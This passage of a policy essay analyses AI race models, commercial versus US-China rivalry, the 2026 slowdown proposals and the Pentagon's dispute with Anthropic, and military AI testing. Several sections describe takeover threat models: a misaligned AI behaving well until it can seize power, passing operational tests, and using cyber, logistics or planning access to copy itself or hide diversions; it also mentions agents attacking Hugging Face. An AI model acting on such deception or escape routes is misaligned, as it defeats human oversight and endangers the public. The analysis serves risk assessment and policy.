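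They find that making the technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both countries always deploy at their limit if each deployment carries less than about a 17% risk. Between about 17% and 20%, the trailing country holds off, and above that the leader does too. Safety research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster, because both countries would stop holding off. The thresholds depend on the other numbers in the example.

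The basic model behaves the same way if safety research removes a fifth of the danger at every safety level, making the chance of disaster 0.8 × (1 − s). With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the follower is more willing to gamble, and the leader has to lower its safety level from 0.6 to 0.35 to stay ahead. The chance of disaster rises from 40% to 52%. The research would have to remove more than about 43% of the danger to bring the chance below the original 40%.

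At an enmity of 1, by contrast, the leader has already cut its safety as far as the follower can push it, so the same research lowers the chance of disaster from 70% to 56%. Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high. It may therefore be most useful in a bitter conflict, which is also when governments are least likely to fund it.

In the basic model a tie is the most dangerous position, but not always when countries can wait. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging country that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. A lagging country that is very hostile and fairly capable gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand, because it expects to lose otherwise. Catching up would make it more careful, because it could then get the same performance at less risk. So setting a hostile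 rival back through an embargo or sabotage could make it more reckless, unless it fell so far behind that it gave up.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) also models a pact in which the country that is behind stays out of one technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it in return. When the prize is large, whether such a pact can hold depends on how far behind that country is.

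### When disaster is worse than defeat

At the highest enmity in these models, a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory, which is an odd assumption if the disaster is human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a catastrophe to be worse than defeat by any amount. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race, and the winner causes a catastrophe 15% of the time if it raced and never if it paused.

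Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, each state prefers to pause, provided the other does too, if the drop from defeat to catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the drop from victory to defeat. If one state is instead far enough ahead to have a 73% chance of winning, this threshold falls to 0.4 for the leader and rises to 2.8 for the state behind, so the leader is more willing to pause and its rival less willing. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a hostile and capable rival that is behind may also take more risks, but the leader sometimes does too, to end the race before the rival causes a disaster.

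A state needs a much stronger fear of catastrophe to pause while its rival races than to pause when its rival does too. When the two are evenly matched, the required levels are 8.9 and 1.6. Fear of AI can therefore protect the safety margin even if the two sides become no friendlier, though that depends on whether each trusts the other to pause.

### Does a lead buy safety?

Some people conclude that the careful side should race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". Rendall and colleagues recount that he wanted the United States to use part of its lead to work on alignment during the intelligence explosion, and then to oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

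The basic model supports part of this. At an enmity of 1, doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give another argument for racing before they argue against it. Alignment research may depend on having the most advanced AI, both to study and to use as automated researchers. If so, slowing down would slow alignment research too, and a race would reduce safety less than it appears to.

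But the leader's safety depends on Δ / e, and racing can raise e as well as Δ. If a national effort increases the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also frightens the rival, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 50%. If the rival speeds up as well, the lead may not grow at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the related criticism that advocates of racing treat the rival's decision to race as fixed, although their own country's behaviour influences it.

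Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing undermines itself. It rests on the idea that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. That advantage is most likely if AI improves extremely fast, which would also leave the least time for methods of control to keep up. Someone who favours racing could reply that AI would speed up alignment research too, but with a three-month lead, people would still have only three months to check that research, and they would be relying on AI whose alignment was itself in doubt.

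They also doubt that a large lead would last. A rival that expected to lose might attack data centres, and it would probably hold back only if it thought it could still win. In that case the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare. The rival might also steal the model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model), as Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. Tight security would make theft harder, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

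Even a secure lead helps only if the leader uses it to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced a goal of global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that OpenAI promised its superintelligence alignment team a fifth of its computing power, never delivered it, and disbanded the team in 2024. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear Germany would lose the war. A lead may also have to last a long time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that catastrophic risks could arise at many stages, some long after the first human-level AI.

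Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest for a country that already has a lead, can protect it, and has a government that wants to use it for safety. Such a country would give up some safety by letting its rival catch up. The argument is much weaker as a reason to start a race, because racing increases hostility immediately and may never produce a lead.

### Where the models mislead

All of these models treat safety as a disadvantage in the race, but some safety work makes AI more useful. A reader commenting on a forum post of the basic model, *ai arms race*, suggests that teams need at least some safety for their AI to work in the real world at all. Training from human feedback, for example, helped alignment researchers and also made chatbots much more helpful. Rivals have a strong reason to keep doing this kind of work.

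Rivalry should therefore most reduce the precautions that customers and militaries would not miss. Developers will fix a model that ignores instructions even when they are in a hurry, because customers won't want it. They have less reason to search for hidden goals, since a model that behaves well until it can take over looks like a good product, and the search takes time without improving performance. Total safety spending could stay level or even rise while spending on the precautions that matter most for preventing takeover falls.

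Leads are also hard to observe. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may each believe they are behind, so both would act like the follower and neither would feel able to use a lead to work on safety. Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about who is ahead would on the whole make a pause easier to sustain, but they have not yet added it to their model, and in the missile race it had the opposite effect.

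The most serious problem is that developers may not believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. In the basic model, every team knows exactly how dangerous its choices are. Suppose instead that both teams underestimate the danger by a fifth. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.35, as it would if research had removed a fifth of the danger. But the danger hasn't changed, so the true chance of disaster is 65% instead of 40%.

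How much enmity adds to the risk also depends on whether the teams judge the danger correctly. If they do, a rise in enmity from 0.5 to 1 adds 30 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If they underestimate the danger by a fifth, the same rise adds only 5 points, because they were already taking most of the risks that greater enmity would have pushed them into.

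## Separating commercial competition from rivalry between states

Race models apply equally to companies and countries, but the difference matters a great deal for judging how much danger a conflict between states adds. If American companies would push each other to move fast regardless of relations between Washington and Beijing, a crisis between the two governments adds little danger, and easing tensions removes little.

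Suppose an American developer is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and three months ahead of its nearest Chinese one. It can spend one month on extra safety tests before a competitor overtakes it. Even perfect relations with China would not give it more time, but a law requiring every American developer to test for longer would. The developer could then test for up to three months before the Chinese rival caught up. However, a government that fears China may refuse to pass that law. Hostility between states can therefore do harm even when the foreign rival is too far behind to put direct pressure on developers, because it can stop governments from restraining companies at home.

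### Telling the two apart

When a developer shortens testing or drops a precaution, the rival it names is weak evidence of whether commercial competition or rivalry between states drove the decision, because companies choose their reasons to suit their audience. In Washington, for example, a company is more likely to persuade officials by citing competition with China than by saying it wants to keep customers from a competitor.

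Release timing is harder to fake. A developer that repeatedly moves up its launches when an American competitor is about to release something, and ignores Chinese launches, is responding to the American competitor. But a single case proves little, because the leading companies now release models so often that any launch falls soon after another company's.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a US defence contract worth up to $200 million, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. It also pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power, one of several huge deals listed in Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). The whole defence contract would cover about five days of those payments. The rest has to come from customers and investors, which fits the description in Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*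 (2026) of a few companies racing for market share and investors' cash. A government can still have a lot of influence without providing money, for instance by deciding who may buy chips.

### A dropped pledge and a petition

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited that decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

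A promise to stop alone puts a company at a disadvantage if any other developer, domestic or foreign, carries on, so Anthropic's decision by itself fits either kind of rivalry. Its timing doesn't help distinguish them, because Anthropic changed a policy and not a release date. The company's later requests are more informative. In June it called for a globally coordinated way to pause. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted regulation to cover every leading American developer, so that none would lose out by slowing down. That request would make little sense if only Chinese developers worried him. Domestic competition probably explains more of the decision, though we can't be sure from requests made in June and September what the company's leaders were thinking in February.

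The petition "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included Amodei. About a quarter of them signed anonymously, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text.

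The signers said no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." They did not specify whether that pressure came from companies or states, but they asked for an international effort, which implied that a deal among American companies would not be enough. One signer, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The petition asked for the means to slow down later, but signing it committed nobody to doing so.

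### The offer to slow down in September 2026

A better test would be to remove one of the rivalries and see whether the rush continued. Something fairly close to that happened in September 2026, when the heads of the leading American developers all said within about a day that they wanted to go slower.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Later that week, on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.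 He did not want to halt training, but he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment.

His plan had three steps. First, Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, including to the training process, and he wanted governments to require this of its competitors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

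China appeared in the plan both as a partner and as a limit. Amodei thought that democracies could slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian states allowed. He therefore wanted to keep advanced chips from China and to stop Chinese companies from stealing model weights or training their models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation. He described four possible agreements with Beijing, from easiest to hardest:

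- a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which he considered feasible
- testing of models before release through a global standards body, which would be hard to enforce
- a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on Cold War caps on missiles, which was only just possible
- a full pause, which was unlikely any time soon.

Elon Musk of xAI replied within hours that "Dario is right", although Anthropic is a big customer of his data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised evaluators the same access. He said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were also supportive. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, dismissed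 the risks as overblown.

| Company | What it said or promised in September | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access for outside evaluators, at once and alone | Evaluators began work; an internal speed limit on AI improving AI |
| OpenAI | The same access; a delay to its share offering | Signed a White House accord |
| Google DeepMind | Support for slowing down | Google signed the accord |
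| xAI | Support for slowing down | Signed the accord |
| Microsoft | Support for slowing down | Was not among the accord's signers |

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump flatly refused a slowdown, called the warnings a hoax, and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. David Sacks, the investor who has shaped much of Trump's AI policy, gave reasons unrelated to China. He said that companies could slow down without anyone's permission, that they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that the leading companies wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors.

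China's government did not welcome the slowdown either. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). The state-run Global Times called the slowdown a bid for market dominance and quoted Sacks in support. It noted that Amodei's essay came out the day after reports of Anthropic's plans to sell shares. The suspicious timing does not show that the danger is invented, but the newspaper was right that the companies were still buying computing power and preparing new models.

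On 29 September Trump got six companies to sign a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". It sets out four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. Amodei called the accord only "a start". OpenAI launched a set of more autonomous AI products the same day.

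By November Anthropic's evaluators had begun work, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. Anthropic was already running a 14-day version of that limit internally, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). But Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and sold shares to the public ten days later. On 20 November METR reported that the length of tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months.

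The promises produced more outside scrutiny but no visible slowdown. Some of the autumn's models were probably in training before September, so three months was a short trial. But the companies kept releasing models after saying they wanted to slow down. Martin describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would slow down only if sure that the others would not take advantage. He adds that the prospect of share offerings valuing them at over a trillion dollars also discouraged them from slowing down. Both pressures would exist without China. China did affect the remedy, since Trump gave the lead over China as a reason not to impose a common limit. But his preference for light regulation and his disbelief in the danger might have been enough to make him reject a limit anyway.

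### How real is the race with China?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, shares Rendall and colleagues' doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* and *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), he argues that the US-China race is largely a story told by American actors. If so, the United States may be cutting back on safety to win a race that China has not entered.

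China's apparent strategy gives this view some support. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China accepts models one or two years behind America's while it spends about ten years catching up in chips. China hopes to win by putting AI into factories, drones and robots sooner. A government that expected superintelligence soon would probably not accept that gap, since the leader might build it first and make the drones irrelevant. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) also asks what "leading in AI" means, and how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when energy, manufacturing and alliances matter too. Bauschard still thinks the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

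However, there is good evidence that China competes close to the frontier. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public American models, much less than the one or two years in the "fast follow" account. Chinese companies have also smuggled in enough American chips to matter. By one projection in the Astral Codex Ten essay, the United States would add only about 10 times as much computing power as China in 2026 with smuggling, compared with 31 times as much without it. The essay also names one prominent exception to Chinese indifference about superintelligence, Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* warns against making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions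 on its Chinese competitors.

This evidence shows that Chinese companies want excellent models and that the state wants its own chips, but not that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence first. The difference matters because a follower's progress depends partly on the leader's. One US official told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. To the extent that the official is right, an American slowdown would slow China too. But with a gap of three months, the Americans would have to find out quickly whether it did.

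Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China is not racing, the rivalry could still raise the risk of takeover, because American officials act on what they believe. The United States would then mainly need better information about China, rather than a treaty, which limits what two racing countries do.

### What safety rules would cost

The Astral Codex Ten essay also estimates how much of its lead the United States would lose by regulating AI safety. It considers bills such as California's SB 53, which require large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and report the results. A company might spend $25 million to replace the work of two independent testing groups, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train a model of the GPT-6 generation. People at AI companies suggested that staff time and delay would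 raise this to about 1% of training costs. Outside audits and tracking the location of chips might add another 1%.

With ten times China's computing power, the United States could train a model ten times as large. If safety rules raised its costs by 2%, it could train one about 9.8 times as large. The essay equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so at a steady rate of growth the rules would shorten that lead by three to six days. A 20% rise in costs would shorten it by one to two months. By contrast, selling China advanced chips could cut a tenfold advantage to about twofold, which on the same scale would shorten the lead by roughly 8 to 17 months. The author finds it odd that Sacks opposes safety rules, citing the race with China, while trying to loosen the limits on chip sales.

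Some safety rules might even lengthen a country's lead over its rivals. Measures that stop an AI from escaping a data centre also make it harder for spies to get in, and chip tracking would expose smugglers.

The estimate is convincing for the reporting and testing requirements it covers. These would delay developers by only a few days, so fear of China is a poor reason to reject them. The estimate is much less relevant to the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September. More computing power would not shorten three extra months of testing, and that delay could use up the whole lead if Raschka's figure is right. Competition with China would therefore become a serious objection once safety measures were ambitious enough to change the pace of AI.

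### How each rivalry feeds the other

According to Astral Codex Ten, industry leaders invoke the race with China to avoid regulation, then ask to sell China their best technology. Nvidia, for example, has pressed for years to export advanced chips there. Worse relations with China would make this argument against regulation more persuasive even if Chinese developers were no closer to catching up.

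Conversely, state contracts let a government use commercial competition for its own ends. When Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the Department of War, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept it. Hundreds of their employees objected in a letter quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, saying that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". A company that would have kept its limits as the only supplier may drop them if the contract would otherwise go to a competitor. Conflict between states creates the demand for military AI, but in this case rivalry between firms weakens the limits.

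The companies can also present themselves as national champions, whose success is the country's. Amodei's plan partly does this by making a large American lead the condition for slowing down. The plan has a sensible argument behind it, but Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times read the chip controls as an attempt to preserve American dominance. That reading gives Beijing more reason to build its own chips and less reason to accept the speed limit Amodei wants. This is a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look threatening to another and provoke a response.

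Rivalry between states has also provided a means of restraining AI companies. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's most advanced models off the market for about three weeks because it feared that users could get round their protections against hacking. Garekar explains that the government had to rely on export-control law because the country had no AI-specific safety law.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a law putting American developers under a common limit has become more likely. Such a law would remove much of the pressure they now put on each other. Their nearest competitor outside the law would then be Chinese, so relations between the United States and China would matter more to the safety margin than they do today.

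## Judging whether armed forces would deploy AI recklessly or cautiously

A law that slowed American developers could still leave armed forces free to give AI a dangerous amount of power. War plausibly pushes them to do so, because a drone that finds its own target still works when the enemy jams its radio link, and an army that picks targets in minutes has an advantage over one that takes hours. But officers also tend to distrust what they can't test and command, because a weapon that goes wrong may kill their own soldiers. Hasty deployment would raise d, the chance that takeover-capable AI is misaligned and that people give it real power, while officers' distrust would lower it.

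An army can be hasty about some uses of AI and distrustful of others. For example, it may be strict about weapons that fire on their own but relaxed about software that plans its supplies or breaks into enemy computers. An AI trying to take over might find that software more useful than the weapons.

### How the Pentagon tests and approves weapons

A new American weapon normally begins with a written statement of what it has to do. In developmental testing, engineers check whether it meets its specifications. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions, ideally against people playing a clever enemy. It should go into service only after these tests, and testers are supposed to watch for later changes that call for new ones.

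The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets extra rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. Three senior officials must approve most of these weapons before formal development starts and again before they enter service. The weapon has to work against an enemy who adapts to it. It must also stay within the time and area its commander intended, and stop or request human input if it can't. Operators need a clear way to switch its functions off. If a later version has substantially different algorithms, targets or surroundings, it needs both approvals again.

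Some weapons are exempt from senior review, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, when armed forces are most likely to rush.

Critics have also found the directive vague. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the 2023 revision missed a chance to clear up such ambiguities. Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision made the rules easier to follow without adding major new limits. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

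The directive's most important gap for takeover risk is that it does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or any system that isn't a weapon.

### Whether soldiers trust AI too much

People can make two opposite mistakes with a machine's advice. Automation bias is relying on it more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion is rejecting it when it is better than one's own judgment. Both have killed people. In 2003, faults in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents with three deaths. In 1988 the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) recount in *What is Human in Judgment?*

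*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured both mistakes in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw an aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually got advice, which could be wrong, from an adviser described as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their answer.

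People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and those who knew the most relied on it about as much as they should. This is mildly worrying for an army that gives AI to everybody at once, because many of its users will know only a little.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. How well the adviser had been tested also mattered more to the cadets, who changed their answers 8.5% of the time for a thoroughly tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing. The civilians' figures were 11.7% and 11.4%.

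This is encouraging, but the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians, who were hardly better than chance. So the cadets may have ignored advice because they needed it less. And nobody in the experiment was tired, frightened or under fire.

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran a conjoint experiment on senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. This kind of experiment varies several features of an imagined system at once to see which ones change people's opinions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports that the officers trusted AI more with strategic decisions if its purpose was non-lethal, if it was precise, if humans kept some control and if there was international oversight. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024) reports that officers were generally doubtful about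 teaming up with AI in a war against a near-equal enemy.

However, Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve systems they do not trust. An officer might do so because a superior wants the system or because the enemy has something similar. Surveys of trust therefore probably overstate how cautious officers would be in practice.

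The caution in these studies is also directed at unreliable AI. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A misaligned system that behaved perfectly while it waited for a chance to take over would gain this kind of trust. It might also recognise operational tests and pass them. Cautious militaries should therefore be much better at keeping out unreliable AI than deceptive AI.

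### Cuts to testing and the 2026 strategy

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is independent of the people who develop and buy weapons. It approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met the required standards. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to about 45, saying some of its work was redundant. The armed services still test their own weapons, but they usually want a weapon they have spent years on to pass.

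Hegseth went further in a memo on AI strategy of 9 January 2026, by which time the administration was calling the Pentagon the Department of War. The Department of War (2026) told its staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo doesn't define alignment, and it may mean agreement between offices rather than the goals of AI systems. Its practical orders are clearer:

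- New AI models should reach the troops within 30 days of their public release.
- Testing and certification appear on a list of "blockers" to eliminate, along with security approvals for new software.
- A monthly board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.
- Officials who refuse to share data for AI have to justify the refusal within seven days.
- Future funding depends mainly on how much people use an AI system and how much it helps them.

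Because of the last of these, a unit that holds a system back for more tests will record less use and may lose money. Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI also face a budget review. In a speech reported by Air University, Hegseth said barriers such as testing now counted as "operational risks".

Thirty days is also very little time to find hidden goals in a new model, which even developers can't yet do reliably. Directive 3000.09 would still require a new approval for a weapon with substantially new algorithms, but an AI planning tool could get a new model every month without one.

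It is hard to say how much of this comes from rivalry with other countries. The memo calls military AI a race and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which suggests an arms race can weaken caution even without fighting. But Hegseth also disliked bureaucracy and what he called "utopian idealism", so he might have cut testing even without a rival.

Rivalry seems to make the public more willing to support AI weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, in which 39% supported developing AI weapons. Support rose to 53% if another country was building them.

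### The dispute over Claude

Hegseth's memo also required contracts to allow "any lawful use" of AI. Anthropic's contracts ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop those limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that frontier AI was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital, and said the department had turned down an offer of joint research to make them more reliable.

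On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). In August a federal judge in California called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). But in September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a parallel case under a different law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and Morse expects the full court to grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

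The Pentagon's position was partly a demand for control. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users had requested. Amodei had said that, as far as he knew, the two limits had never hindered the military's adoption of Claude. Commanders can reasonably object to software that may refuse an order during an operation. The military habit of distrusting what it can't command therefore led here to the removal of a safeguard. The majority left it to the President and the Secretary of War to balance the risks, so courts may not be much of a check either.

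The department replaced Claude quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that by 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said depending on a single model had been a mistake.

The outcome is mixed for takeover risk. A military that can drop a model within about six months is less dependent on it than in Christiano's story of many systems failing together, and having several suppliers makes it less likely that one misaligned model is in use everywhere. But the Pentagon replaced one AI with others rather than with people, and the remaining suppliers have seen that the company that objected lost its place.

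### AI in the wars in Ukraine and Iran

Recent fighting gives some support to both expectations about war. Kahn and colleagues report that Ukraine uses systems called Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine data from battlefield sensors and recommend actions. Amodei says Ukraine also uses partially autonomous weapons. The United States used its Maven Smart System heavily in the 2026 war against Iran, where it helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Maven picks out possible targets from images and other data and passes them to commanders, reportedly in minutes instead of hours or days.

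Humans still make the decisions when they use these decision-support systems, but with far fewer people helping them. Before the war, an American unit with Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of over 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If AI does the work of the rest, few people are left who could notice a subtly wrong recommendation, or do the work themselves if the system had to be switched off.

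How carefully people check an AI system's output depends on their orders as well as the technology. Early reports claimed that Israeli officers had only seconds to review targets from Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept.

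War can also make armed forces more cautious. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that an advanced military AI would at first have blind spots that a motivated enemy could find and exploit. In Ukraine, he notes, each innovation has provoked countermeasures, from jamming to simple nets against drones. An army that saw its AI fail this way would have good reason to test the next version better. Weisiger expects only a modest advantage from being first, but he warns that leaders who believe the grander claims about AI may rush regardless. Enemies also expose weaknesses that they can exploit, but they have no particular reason to reveal that an AI is disloyal to its owner, even if they notice.

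### China's armed forces

There is much less evidence about China, and no public equivalent of the experiments on American officers. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare, and found that Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and AI that commanders could not trust. These experts know about the problems, but their articles don't show whether generals would wait for solutions before deploying AI. Kahn and colleagues report that China, like the United States and Russia, is experimenting with AI advice in its command structures.

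The Communist Party's control over the People's Liberation Army could make China more or less cautious about deploying AI. The Party has little reason to welcome a system whose decisions nobody can predict. But it also doesn't fully trust its officers, so AI that reported directly to Party leaders and never questioned an order might look safer than a general. Such a system would hold a great deal of power, and if it was misaligned, the Party might find out too late.

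### Why wider access matters more than weapons

A drone that recognises tanks can't plan a takeover, because it has no general intelligence and usually does one thing. A more capable AI could do harm with a fleet of such drones, but it would first need to control them. The access most useful for that comes from systems that look less alarming:

| Military use of AI | Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | What a misaligned AI might gain |
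|---|---|---|
| Weapons that choose their own targets | Usually | Direct use of force |
| Cyber operations | No | Ways into other computers, and places to copy itself |
| Supply and logistics | No | Control of equipment, and chances to hide what it diverts |
| Planning and command advice | No | Influence over what leaders believe and order |
| Office assistants | No | Messages, documents and the trust of millions of staff |

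Other safeguards still apply to these uses. For example, new software normally needs a security approval, although the January strategy lists those approvals among its blockers. The strategy also calls for AI agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence from choosing a target to attacking it. It aims to give three million people access to the leading models, at all levels of secrecy, through a platform called GenAI.mil.

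Anthropic's two limits did not restrict most of this access. In his statement, Amodei defended Claude's existing military uses, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. According to Gordon Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic had half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency working on offensive cyber operations in June 2026, three months after the Pentagon declared Claude a risk. A company can maintain its limits on autonomous weapons while its AI gets some of the access that a takeover would need.

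For now, the military's slowness limits some of this. One official told Vincent in September that he could not build agents or connect AI to his inbox on GenAI.mil, and that a job that took four hours on government systems took him 20 minutes with Claude at home. These restrictions may come more from old computer systems than from caution, and the department intends to remove them. In July it was already training sailors in Hawaii to build agents. Another official had told staff not to bring him any work they hadn't run through AI at least once.

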